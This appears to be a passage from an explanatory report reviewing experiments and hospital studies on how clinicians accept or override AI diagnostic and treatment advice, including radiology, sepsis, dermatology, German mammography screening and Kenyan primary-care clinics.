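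Early treatment may also cause harm. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) studied 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol called for vasopressin once norepinephrine reached 0.25 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Of the patients who received vasopressin earlier than the protocol specified, 47.4% developed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, compared with 13.2% of those whose physicians withheld it too long. These groups were small (apparently 9 of 19 patients and 5 of 38), and the physicians who started early may have been responding to something worrying. OVISS recommended vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20, below that hospital's threshold, so a trial of its policy would need to record heart-rhythm problems as well as deaths.

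## Experiments on how clinicians respond to AI advice

A trial of a good treatment policy could still fail if physicians followed its wrong recommendations and ignored its good ones. Experiments can test for this because the researchers know which recommendations are wrong. The two most important rates are g, the share of correct advice that clinicians accept, and b, the share of wrong advice that they accept. Both rates are 100% for a clinician who always follows the AI and 0% for one who always ignores it. The gap between g and b shows how well clinicians can tell correct advice from wrong advice. Many studies report only a change in overall accuracy, which doesn't reveal either rate.

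### Wrong advice about chest X-rays

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) asked 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight patients from a chest X-ray and a short history. Each case came with a suggested diagnosis, which was accurate in six cases and wrong in two, chosen at random for each participant. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants it came from an AI system and others it came from an experienced radiologist.

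Radiologists performed 40% better with accurate advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians 38% better. Whether they thought the advice came from an AI made no significant difference to their diagnoses. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it, but they relied on it just as much. Physicians' opinions of AI may therefore be a poor guide to how they will use it. This is a reason for caution about surveys that ask physicians what they would do if they disagreed with an AI.

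Among the radiologists, 28% gave the wrong diagnosis in both cases with wrong advice, and 28% were right in both. Among the other physicians, 42% were wrong both times and 17% were right both times. Two cases are too few to show a lasting trait, although Gaube and colleagues describe those who were wrong both times as susceptible to bad advice. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of error in each case, about 25% would be wrong twice and 25% right twice, which is close to the actual result. Because the experiment had no group that worked without advice, the difference of about 40% combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice.

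A 2023 experiment in *JAMA* did measure clinicians' accuracy without AI. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed real cases of acute respiratory failure. An AI model assessed whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Half of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the areas of the X-ray the model had used.

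The clinicians were right about 73% of the time on their own. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without the heat map and 4.4 points with it. The researchers also deliberately trained some models to be biased, including one that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or older. These models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. The heat maps showed that the biased models relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density, but the clinicians who saw them still didn't discount the advice enough to restore their accuracy.

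Biased ratings reduced accuracy about four times as much as standard ratings improved it. If these averages applied in practice, a model without heat maps would stop improving accuracy overall once it gave biased ratings to about 20% of patients, because 0.8 × 2.9 roughly equals 0.2 × 11.3. Below that share, the hospital's average accuracy would still improve, but some groups, such as patients over 80, might receive worse diagnoses than before.

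### When outcomes contradict the AI

The participants in these X-ray experiments had no chance to learn from patients' outcomes. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) gave physicians that chance in two experiments about an invented disease and an untested drug. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug had the same effect in both groups, and in the second experiment it had no effect in either.

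At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The researchers defined the correct rating as the recovery rate with the drug minus the recovery rate without it.

| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
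| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The labels clearly affected treatment. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about ten fewer patients in the "low sensitivity" group. Since the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, this meant about five fewer recoveries among 30 patients. Neither the physicians' general attitudes to AI nor their ratings of this system's reliability predicted how often they gave the drug.

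It is less certain that the physicians ignored what they saw. In the first experiment, a typical physician treated 27 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 others. With groups this small, chance alone would make recovery rates differ by at least 10 percentage points about half the time, so a single physician had fairly weak evidence that the labels were wrong. But across 105 physicians, chance should favour each group equally often, and their average ratings still favoured the patients whom the AI had labelled highly sensitive.

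The high ratings for a useless drug may also reflect a mistake that has little to do with AI. In both experiments, the average rating for "highly sensitive" patients was close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Physicians may have judged the drug by how often treated patients got better, without subtracting the recoveries that would have happened anyway.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the physicians were biased or sensibly deferring to the AI. The physicians knew nothing about the disease and didn't know whether anyone had validated the AI, and physicians normally have good reasons to follow an established classification. But a wrong label could be hard to correct in practice, as in the experiment, because physicians who believe it treat fewer of the patients whose outcomes could prove it wrong.

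### Disagreements about ear images

The ear study described earlier tested advice from a real AI model. Three otology professors and ten residents diagnosed 100 images without the AI, then diagnosed them again three months later with its answers on screen. According to *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, they accepted the AI's answer in 79.2% of the 499 disagreements. Their final diagnosis was correct in 95.9% of the cases where they accepted its answer and 31.7% of those where they rejected it.

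These percentages depend heavily on the AI's accuracy, so they are a poor measure of the readers' judgment. The published counts allow more direct estimates of g and b. The AI was wrong about five of the 100 images, so the 13 readers received wrong advice about 65 times. At least 49 of these cases were among the disagreements, because readers accepted a wrong answer 16 times and rejected the AI's answer in favour of the correct one 33 times. The AI was therefore right in 434 to 450 of the 499 disagreements, or 87% to 90%. Readers accepted 379 of those correct answers, so g was between 84% and 87%. They accepted 16 of the 49 to 65 wrong answers, so b was between 25% and 33%.

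The same calculation can be done for each group of readers:

| Readers | Correct advice accepted (g) | Wrong advice accepted (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Otology professors (3) | 76–79% | 13–15% |
| Senior residents (5) | 90–94% | 20–26% |
| Junior residents (5) | 82–85% | 36–53% |

The professors were best at rejecting wrong advice, but they also rejected more of the correct advice than the residents did. With the AI's help, the professors were right 89.7% of the time, compared with 93.8% for senior residents and 95% for the AI alone. The figures for wrong advice are rough because they come from the same five images, and only 13 to 15 of the professors' disagreements involved wrong advice.

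To see how the AI's accuracy affects the published percentages, let w be the share of disagreements in which the AI is right. On a question with two possible answers,

P(correct | accepted) = gw / [gw + b(1 − w)]

P(correct | rejected) = (1 − b)(1 − w) / [(1 − b)(1 − w) + (1 − g)w]

In the next table, g stays at 85% and b at 30%, close to the ear readers' overall rates, and only w changes. The value of 21% comes from the earlier example of patients with surgical scars, for whom the AI was much less accurate.

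| AI right in disagreements (w) | Correct after accepting | Correct after rejecting | Correct in all disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 34% | 84% |
| 50% | 74% | 82% | 78% |
| 21% | 43% | 95% | 73% |

The same clinicians would appear to have much better judgment when they overruled the last AI than when they overruled the first. A hospital therefore can't use the ear study's 31.7% to predict how often its own physicians' overrides will be right, unless its AI is about as accurate relative to its physicians as the AI in that study was to its clinicians.

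The readers reached the correct diagnosis in 412 of the 499 disagreements, but they would have reached it in 434 to 450 if they had always accepted this AI's answer. If the AI had been right in only half of the disagreements, though, the same ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones would have raised accuracy from 50% to 78%.

The study also has practical weaknesses. The reading with AI always came second, so practice or memory could have affected it. In 33 cases, readers changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one even though the AI had agreed with their first answer, so some of their other changes probably had nothing to do with the AI either. The researchers kept only images that two specialists had labelled identically, which removed many of the hardest cases.

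### Sepsis advice at a simulated bedside

Most experiments on treatment advice use written cases, but Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, simulated a small intensive-care ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, paper charts and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 intensive-care physicians assessed six patients with sepsis and chose hourly doses of fluid and vasopressor. They then saw an AI recommendation and could revise their doses. Finally, they said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

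The researchers had invented the recommendations and showed each physician four safe ones and two unsafe ones. Each unsafe recommendation called for far too much or too little of at least one treatment, such as a dramatic increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92% if it includes cases in which physicians asked for a senior colleague's opinion. The abstract compares 92% with 29%, but the 29% doesn't include requests for help, so the fairer comparison is 83% with 29%.

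Stopping a safe recommendation was not necessarily a mistake, because nobody knows the ideal dose and the physicians' own choices varied widely. But it could become a problem in practice if unsafe recommendations are rarer than in the experiment, where they made up a third of all recommendations and about 59% of those physicians stopped. If only one in 20 were unsafe and physicians stopped safe and unsafe recommendations at the same rates as before, about 13% of the stopped recommendations would be unsafe. The other 87% would include any unusual but better treatments that the AI had found and physicians had stopped.

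Asking for help was useful, especially for junior physicians, who wanted a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for senior physicians. An unsafe recommendation made physicians more likely to ask. In one of each physician's two unsafe cases, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the physician's mind. These attempts failed 95% of the time, but two junior physicians who had planned to stop an unsafe recommendation then allowed it.

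Eye-tracking glasses produced usable data for 19 of the physicians. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports that the AI screen drew an average of 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) in unsafe cases and 704 in safe ones. Nearly all the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. The screen also showed four explanations, including the predicted effect on mortality and the patient data that had most influenced the advice. Physicians didn't look at these significantly more in unsafe cases, although the sample was too small to rule out a difference. They also didn't spend significantly more time rechecking the chart or monitor.

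Physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average, but the ratings of individual explanations did not correlate with how much the physicians looked at them. They probably recognised the unsafe doses from their own training, which may be why they did better than the clinicians in the *JAMA* experiment. An intensive-care physician would notice an extreme dose of a familiar drug, but a high probability of pneumonia in an 85-year-old seems plausible.

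### Following part of the advice

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, used real recommendations from the AI Clinician, which suggests combined doses of fluid and vasopressor. They deliberately chose four patients for whom its advice differed from what most clinicians had done. Twenty-four intensive-care clinicians thought aloud as they decided, for each treatment, whether to start or increase it, stop or reduce it, or leave it unchanged. They saw no AI recommendation for the first patient, a recommendation without an explanation for the second, and a recommendation with a different kind of explanation for each of the last two.

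When clinicians had the AI's advice, they chose the overall treatment it recommended about 42% of the time, with or without an explanation. Without the advice, they chose that treatment 33% of the time. Each percentage is based on 24 decisions, so the difference is about two decisions. When clinicians saw explanations, they rated the AI as more useful and said it gave them more confidence, but they also found the cases harder. One clinician had expected the advice to be based on pressure in the veins near the heart, and spent extra effort trying to work out why it relied on a kidney measurement instead.

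Seven clinicians ignored the AI. The largest group, 12 clinicians, negotiated, which is Sivaraman and colleagues' term for accepting some parts of the advice and changing or delaying others. In 14 of their 36 decisions with the AI, they followed its advice on either fluid or vasopressor but not both. For instance, one planned to start a vasopressor as recommended, then noticed that the patient hadn't received any fluid and decided to give some as well. The other five either accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole, or adopted some part of every one.

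Clinicians may be right to accept only part of the AI's advice, but doing so makes the AI's effects harder to predict. Clinicians' agreement with the usual choice of senior physicians fell from 63% to 50% when the AI was present, but only six of the 36 decisions that differed from that choice fully matched the AI's advice. Most of the others were mixtures that neither the senior physicians nor the AI had recommended. The disputed estimate of the AI Clinician's benefit, even if correct, would apply to the complete policy, not to a version in which physicians took the vasopressor advice and chose the fluid themselves.

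### Do explanations help?

Explanations slightly improved accuracy in one study of melanoma diagnosis. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists had an average balanced accuracy, which weights sensitivity and specificity equally, of 79.9% with the AI's prediction alone and 82.7% when explanations were added. Accuracy rose for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that such explanations also increased dermatologists' trust in the system and confidence in their diagnoses. Greater trust raises g, which is helpful, but it may also raise b.

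*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment that measured the effects of correct and incorrect AI advice separately. Participants were randomly assigned to see a skin classifier's prediction alone or with one of three explanations: a heat map, similar images, or a written account by a language model. Among 623 members of the public distinguishing melanomas from harmless moles, the written explanations had the strongest effect in both directions. They raised accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when it was wrong, compared with 8.6 and 14.6 points for the prediction alone.

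The written explanations looked better on average mainly because the AI was right in 10 of each person's 12 cases. If the effects stayed the same, the explanations would be worse than the prediction alone for an AI that was right less than about 58% of the time.

The researchers also tested 153 primary care physicians on a much harder task, naming skin diseases from photographs in their own words. The AI was right in about 79% of cases. On their own, physicians put the correct disease first only 11.5% of the time, and the AI raised this by 21.5 points. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports an improvement of 25.8% with the prediction alone and 17.7% with the written explanations, a difference that was not statistically significant. The explanations did help physicians match their confidence to their accuracy.

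The study's most reassuring finding is that wrong advice with a fluent explanation didn't lower the physicians' accuracy. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* adds that medical students deferred to wrong advice more than physicians did on the same task, and attributes the physicians' resilience to clinical experience. That is plausible, but the physicians also had little accuracy to lose. They were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy couldn't have fallen by 21 points. A fairer test of their resilience would use diseases they can usually diagnose unaided.

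### Judging the case before seeing the advice

Xu and colleagues also varied when people saw the AI's answer. Half made their own diagnosis, then saw the AI's suggestion and decided again. The other half saw the suggestion with the image, made a diagnosis, then reconsidered with the suggestion hidden. When the AI was wrong, both physicians and members of the public did worse if they had seen its answer first. According to Columbia DBMI, physicians were especially likely to defer when they saw the AI's answer first with a written explanation.

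This supports Kempt and Nagel's suggestion that diagnostic software should respond only after the physician has committed to a diagnosis. Timing may also help to explain why results differed between two other experiments. In Festor's experiment, physicians chose their doses before they saw the AI's and stopped most of the unsafe recommendations. In Gaube's, radiologists saw the advice with the X-ray and were wrong in about half of the cases with bad advice. The tasks were too different to attribute this contrast to timing alone. Gaube and colleagues suggest showing advice only when a physician asks for it, though they didn't test this.

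A physician who records a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice may defend that diagnosis even when the advice is correct, which would lower g along with b. Committing first also takes time, and some of the software's value lies in alerting staff to patients nobody has assessed yet.

AI can also give clinicians information without telling them what to do. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) had 25 physicians think aloud about four complicated sepsis cases. It tested eight kinds of cue, such as unusual features of the patient, what other clinicians had done for similar patients, and how the predicted risk would change under different plans.

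Some cues helped physicians by prompting them to re-examine the evidence. One patient's record listed a past heart-valve disease, which the software flagged as unusual, although a recent scan had shown no such disease. Four of the five physicians who saw this flag looked for further evidence and concluded that the patient could tolerate more fluid. Surprising outputs could also prompt new ideas. For one patient, the software predicted the best outcome if the physician stopped both fluid and vasopressor. This puzzled one physician, who then realised that a sedative might be causing the low blood pressure and decided to give some fluid anyway and stop treatment if the patient improved. Counting only how often physicians accepted the AI's advice would miss cases like this, where the advice was useful even though the physician didn't follow it.

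Mentioning a treatment strongly affected whether physicians considered it. One patient might have had too much fluid. Of the 19 physicians whose screens mentioned diuretics (drugs that remove fluid), 12 considered using them and nine of those prescribed them. Of the six who worked without AI, one considered them. Seeing colleagues' choices also made some physicians doubt their plans, particularly when hardly anyone had done the same. In the 2023 study, clinicians had worried that such information would teach beginners to copy common mistakes. None of these sepsis cases had a known right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the cues improved treatment.

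### What vignettes and simulations leave out

Researchers need many errors to get a useful result from a short session, so wrong advice is much more common in experiments than a hospital should accept. It made up about 21% of the advice to physicians in Xu's experiment, 25% in Gaube's and 33% in Festor's. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, gave one group advice from ChatGPT-4o with deliberate errors in three of six cases. All participants had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. A physician who sees one error in 100 recommendations may stop checking for them, so b could be higher on a ward than in an experiment. But the physician might also have used the software long enough to learn where it tends to fail, which would lower b.

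Written cases also give the clinician and the AI nearly the same information, so the clinician loses the advantage of seeing the patient. These experiments may therefore underestimate how often a physician would be right to override the AI. Festor's mannequin had vital signs and a physical body, but the physicians couldn't observe how it responded to treatment over several hours.

Physicians treating sepsis often give a small amount of fluid and wait to see what happens. One clinician told Sivaraman and colleagues that "response to treatment is diagnostic information." On a ward, a physician can therefore test doubtful advice cautiously and change course. Most of these experiments required one decision per patient and recorded it as final, so they may exaggerate the harm from accepting bad advice.

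Other differences could make real decisions worse. Participants in the simulated ward had no time pressure and no other patients waiting, and they knew that researchers were watching. They also knew that nobody had yet tested the AI on live patients, which may have made them more careful than they would be with a product their hospital had bought. Junior physicians relied heavily on senior opinions, which may be unavailable at night.

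The volunteers may not be typical either. Gaube's participants had about six years of experience on average, and Vinas and colleagues recruited physicians through an online survey platform where they reported their own profession. All these experiments used past or invented cases, so the researchers could count changed diagnoses and doses but not deaths, complications or unnecessary procedures.

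## Observations from hospitals and clinics that use AI

Studies of AI in routine care follow real patients, but the researchers don't know in advance which recommendations are wrong, and often they never find out. At an American hospital and in Germany's breast-screening programme, researchers recorded what radiologists did but didn't control who used the AI. In Kenya, researchers randomly chose which clinicians had it, so differences in care between the groups are better evidence of its effect.

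### Conflicting results in three radiology departments

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) describes ten months of fieldwork at a large teaching hospital, beginning in January 2019. The researchers observed radiologists for more than 500 hours and took notes on over 1,000 cases. The 40 radiologists worked in three departments, which used AI to look for lung cancer on CT scans and breast cancer on mammograms, and to estimate children's bone age from hand X-rays. In all three, the radiologists formed their own opinion before displaying the AI's. The two opinions conflicted in most of the cases observed, and none of the tools gave a reason for its result.

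Only the lung radiologists regularly looked into these conflicts. When the AI circled a spot they had not flagged, they zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices of the scan, changed the contrast and compared older scans. They never learned why the AI had marked a spot, but they could often resolve the conflict by checking the scan. For example, a blood vessel continues from one slice to the next, while a nodule (a small lump that may be cancer) ends abruptly. One radiologist found three unexpected marks on a scan, accepted two and rejected the third. Another traced two marks to normal pieces of bone that can resemble nodules.

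The breast radiologists each assessed more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on most of them. Their AI often marked old scars and calcium deposits that had not changed for years. They usually glanced at an unexpected mark and dismissed it. "It's not worth my time to evaluate it," one said. They also disregarded the AI when it failed to mark something that worried them. One radiologist called a woman back because of a spot the AI had not marked. A week later, a colleague looked at the new images and judged the spot benign. The AI may have been right, but nobody knew how her health would develop.

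The bone-age tool gave its estimates in years and months, while the radiologists compared each X-ray with a textbook that had one picture for each year of age. When the two conflicted, the radiologists looked at the X-ray and the pictures again and rarely changed their minds. Many of these conflicts may not have mattered, because estimates of eight and a half and nearly ten can still lead to the same conclusion about whether a child's bone age is normal. In published tests, the tool matched specialists on that conclusion in over 95% of cases.

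Lebovitz and colleagues suggest several reasons why only one department investigated. A CT scan contains much more to examine than a single X-ray, the breast radiologists were under the most time pressure, and the lung radiologists believed the AI detected things they could miss. The study covered only one department for each tool, so we can't tell which of these reasons mattered. The breast AI may also have produced more useless marks, in which case it was sensible to ignore most of them.

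Using AI took extra time in all three departments, even for simple cases, although the researchers don't report how many minutes it added. They warn that managers who buy AI to save time may push radiologists to accept or ignore its results without thinking. The lung radiologists thought the extra time was worthwhile. When one of them found that the AI was down, the radiologist set the scan aside and phoned a technician before reluctantly reporting without it.

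### Second looks at mammograms in Germany

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the PRAIM study of more than 460,000 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The women's records made it possible to count how often a second look found cancer, which the fieldwork could not do. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms. If either found something suspicious, they discussed the case with a senior radiologist at a consensus conference, which decided whether to call the woman back for tests.

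The AI, a commercial product called Vara MG, had a "safety net" feature. If the radiologist had just judged a scan normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked. The radiologist then had to accept or reject the suggestion. Kempt and Nagel recommended this order, with the AI's opinion coming after the clinician's.

Each of 260,739 women had at least one radiologist who used the AI software. The AI rated 3,959 of their examinations as suspicious enough for an alert but displayed only 2,233 alerts, presumably because the radiologists had already found many of the others suspicious. The radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, or 48%. The conferences then recalled 541 of these women, and 204 had cancer.

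The AI also labelled some scans as normal, and radiologists sometimes disagreed with that label. The table compares the two kinds of conflict.

| | AI suspicious, radiologist changed a normal reading | AI normal, radiologist suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Women discussed at a conference | 1,077 | 8,032 |
| Women recalled for tests | 541 | 1,905 |
| Cancers found | 204 | 20 |
| Recalls for each cancer found | 2.7 | 95 |

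An accepted alert was therefore far more likely to lead to a cancer diagnosis than a radiologist's suspicion about a scan that the AI had labelled normal. This is partly because the developers set the thresholds to produce alerts on only about 1.5% of examinations and normal labels on about 60%, so the AI had to be much more confident to contradict a normal reading. But the 20 cancers show that radiologists who overruled the normal label were sometimes right.

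Eisemann and colleagues state that radiologists would have missed the 204 cancers without the safety net. That is plausible for most of them, although the second radiologist might have flagged some anyway. The benefit to the women is also uncertain. Of the 204 cancers, 61 (30%) were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous, compared with 20% of all the cancers found in the AI group.

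The main unknown is how many of the 1,156 women whose alerts radiologists rejected had cancer. If none did, the radiologists accepted every correct alert and 43% of the wrong ones. If cancer was as common among the rejected alerts as among the accepted ones, they missed about 219 cancers and accepted 48% of both correct and wrong alerts, so their judgment didn't help separate the two. Both calculations assume that the conferences didn't dismiss any cancers. The number missed is probably between 0 and 219. Eisemann and colleagues planned to investigate this with two to three years of follow-up.

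Wrong alerts had fairly limited consequences, because the conferences dismissed about half of the accepted alerts without recalling the woman. However, radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on examinations with a safety-net alert, compared with 30 seconds on those the AI had left unclassified and 16 seconds on those it had labelled normal.

### Warnings about errors in Kenyan clinics

The German alerts addressed only whether a scan might show cancer. AI Consult, the traffic-light software for Kenyan clinical officers, checks the whole visit, from missing vital signs to the final prescription. Penda Health, which runs the clinics, tested it in early 2025 by randomly giving it to about half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for nearly 40,000 visits. OpenAI, which makes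 the underlying model, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

Clinicians could ignore a yellow warning, but a red one covered the screen until they acknowledged it. They could then change their plan or keep it. The software also ran in the background for clinicians without access, without showing them its warnings, so Penda could compare how many visits in each group ended with a red warning unresolved.

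At first the warnings made little difference, and 35–40% of visits ended in red whether or not clinicians could see them. Some of the reasons were practical. The software had become slow because so many clinicians were using it at once, and some red warnings did not appear reliably. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. In earlier tests, clinicians had also found it awkward to reverse a plan they had just explained to a patient.

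Penda made the software faster and coached clinicians to write their notes during the visit. It also appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to help the others, and told clinicians how their rate of unresolved warnings compared with their peers'. The share of visits ending with a red warning then fell to 20% among clinicians with access to the software and stayed at about 40% among the others. The share of visits with an initial red warning also fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with access, which suggests that they had learned to avoid some mistakes, or at least to write notes that the software would not flag.

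To find out whether care had improved, 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the AI. In the main study period, after the coaching began, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. During the first month, the reduction in treatment errors was 4% and not statistically significant. The raters saw only the notes, and the AI prompted clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the record rather than the care. Pairs of raters also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error.

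The ratings also give a rough idea of how often the warnings were right. The table shows how often physicians found an error, grouped by the colour of the AI's last output on that part of the visit. It includes visits with clinicians who couldn't see the colours.

| AI's last output | Error in diagnosis | Error in treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

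A red warning was informative, but the physicians found no meaningful diagnostic error in more than half of the visits that ended in red. The green results, where the AI had no objection, may be more worrying. The physicians found a diagnostic error in about a fifth of these visits and a treatment error in a third, and they considered these false confirmations. The colours did not indicate whether clinicians had made errors in choosing diagnostic tests, as the error rate was about 30% for all three colours.

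### Harmful advice and unheeded advice

Two safety reviews of an earlier version of AI Consult, which gave advice only when clinicians clicked a button, reached different results. Penda's own staff examined 100 randomly chosen cases and rated none of the advice as unsafe. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, by Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, reports that a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of them. At that rate, the chance of finding no harmful advice in Penda's sample would have been about 1 in 3,000, so the reviewers must have used different standards or the advice must have changed between the two reviews. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of the visits the panel reviewed.

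The expert panel in the later randomised trial was more critical of the clinicians than of the AI. Agweyu and colleagues report that the panel judged 716 of the clinicians' 1,000 responses to red warnings unjustified. Only 195 of the responses had followed the advice fully, so the panel must have judged at least 521 (65%) of the other 805 unjustified. This suggests that many departures from the AI's advice were mistakes. But the panel judged after the event from what the clinicians had written, and some clinicians may have had good reasons that they did not record.

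Better compliance might not have measurably improved patients' health. In the trial, treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. NPR describes a 23% decrease in failures, based on an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77. The adjustment was needed because clinics contributed unequal numbers of patients to the two groups. For example, one clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial did not establish a benefit. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

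The warnings had an inconsistent effect on visit length. In Korom's study, clinicians with AI spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit, compared with 13.0 minutes for those without it. In the later trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups.

### What clinicians want to know

In the Dutch interviews, Mingels and Penders found that AI experts and clinicians had different ideas about what information a user needs. The experts focused on a system's technical characteristics and performance figures, while clinicians wanted to know how to use and act on an output in their own work. Clinicians also tried systems out to learn how they behave. This experience might help a clinician recognise a familiar kind of error, but it takes time to acquire and may be of little use after the system is updated.

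Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*. They valued explanations mostly in complicated or unfamiliar cases, and wanted them to be clear, plausible and useful for deciding what to do. The clinicians expected to need explanations less as they gained experience with a tool. Their preference for plausible explanations is understandable, but it could make them less likely to trust a correct alert based on a sign they don't yet know about.

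The interviewers also showed the clinicians real examples in which software had correctly predicted that a patient would deteriorate. Two methods of explaining these predictions gave different reasons. For one patient, the first method's main reason was the vital sign that later set off the hospital's alarm, but the second method did not list that sign. The clinicians weren't very concerned about this, as long as the alert was accurate. But on a ward they would not yet know whether it was accurate, and the interviews did not test how they would respond to a convincing explanation of a wrong alert. None of the 14 clinicians had used AI-driven alerts at work, and three still worked with paper charts.

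Clinicians who had used AI at work made more specific complaints. In a survey of Penda staff, one wrote that AI Consult gave a red warning about injections even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Others complained that it kept changing its advice or recommended treatments their clinics did not have. A clinician in this position needs a way to report the error and someone to correct the software, but the Dutch clinicians had reported little such support. Penda did collect complaints and adjust the warnings, for example by telling the AI not to ask for tests its clinics couldn't perform.

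Penda's clinicians still liked the tool. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* combined records of the tool's use in 2024 with accounts from 42 staff members. Agweyu and colleagues summarise the findings, writing that clinical officers saw the tool as an aid that made their reasoning more thorough and left the decisions to them. Vyonne Njeri, who found the infant's heart defect after a yellow warning, told NPR that the recommendations were helpful about half the time and rarely wrong.

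### Ignored alerts and missing outcomes

Investigators cannot always tell whether a clinician saw an AI warning, even after a patient dies. Early in Korom's study, an infant came to a Penda clinic with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen. AI Consult produced several red warnings to give oxygen and recheck the child's breathing. The infant died. Penda was not yet recording whether clinicians had acknowledged warnings, and the display was unreliable at the time, so the investigators could not tell whether the clinician had ignored the advice or never received it. In the comparison group, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after a visit in which the software had produced red warnings that the clinician could not see.

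The whole study produced only 12 safety reports, including those on these two deaths, and none listed the AI's advice as a cause of harm. But staff file such reports when they notice a problem, and they are less likely to notice one if a patient recovers slowly after an unnecessary treatment or goes elsewhere for care. Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits, but got answers for fewer than 40% of them.

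Patients' behaviour after a visit can also be a misleading measure of their care. Korom and colleagues found that 12.3% of patients who had received only appropriate medicines later sought care outside Penda, compared with 7.9% of those given inappropriate ones. Some patients may have expected an antibiotic they didn't need. If a clinic judged AI Consult by how many patients went elsewhere, a correct warning against an antibiotic could count as a failure.

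Clinicians' feedback on the AI is also incomplete. They could give each output a thumbs up or thumbs down, but they rated only one output in eight. Of those ratings, 94.5% were positive. The clinicians who left the most red warnings unresolved improved little, and their rate of unresolved warnings was rising again by the end of the study. A few people can therefore stop paying attention without it showing in the average.

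Clinicians who respond to alerts may also differ from those who don't, in ways that affect their patients. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital's AI gives 500 alerts on quiet shifts and 500 on busy ones. Staff respond to 80% of the alerts on quiet shifts and 30% on busy ones. Whether or not anyone responds, 10% of these patients die on quiet shifts and 16% on busy ones. Mortality would then be 11.6% among patients whose alerts received a response and 14.7% among the others. Responding would appear to have cut deaths by a fifth, although it had made no difference.

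Something similar happened in the German study, where radiologists could choose for each examination whether to use the AI software. The worklist showed them in advance which scans the AI had labelled normal. Some read those scans with the AI software and then switched to their usual program for the others, because it had better tools for examining suspicious areas. The AI group therefore contained more of the easy, healthy cases.

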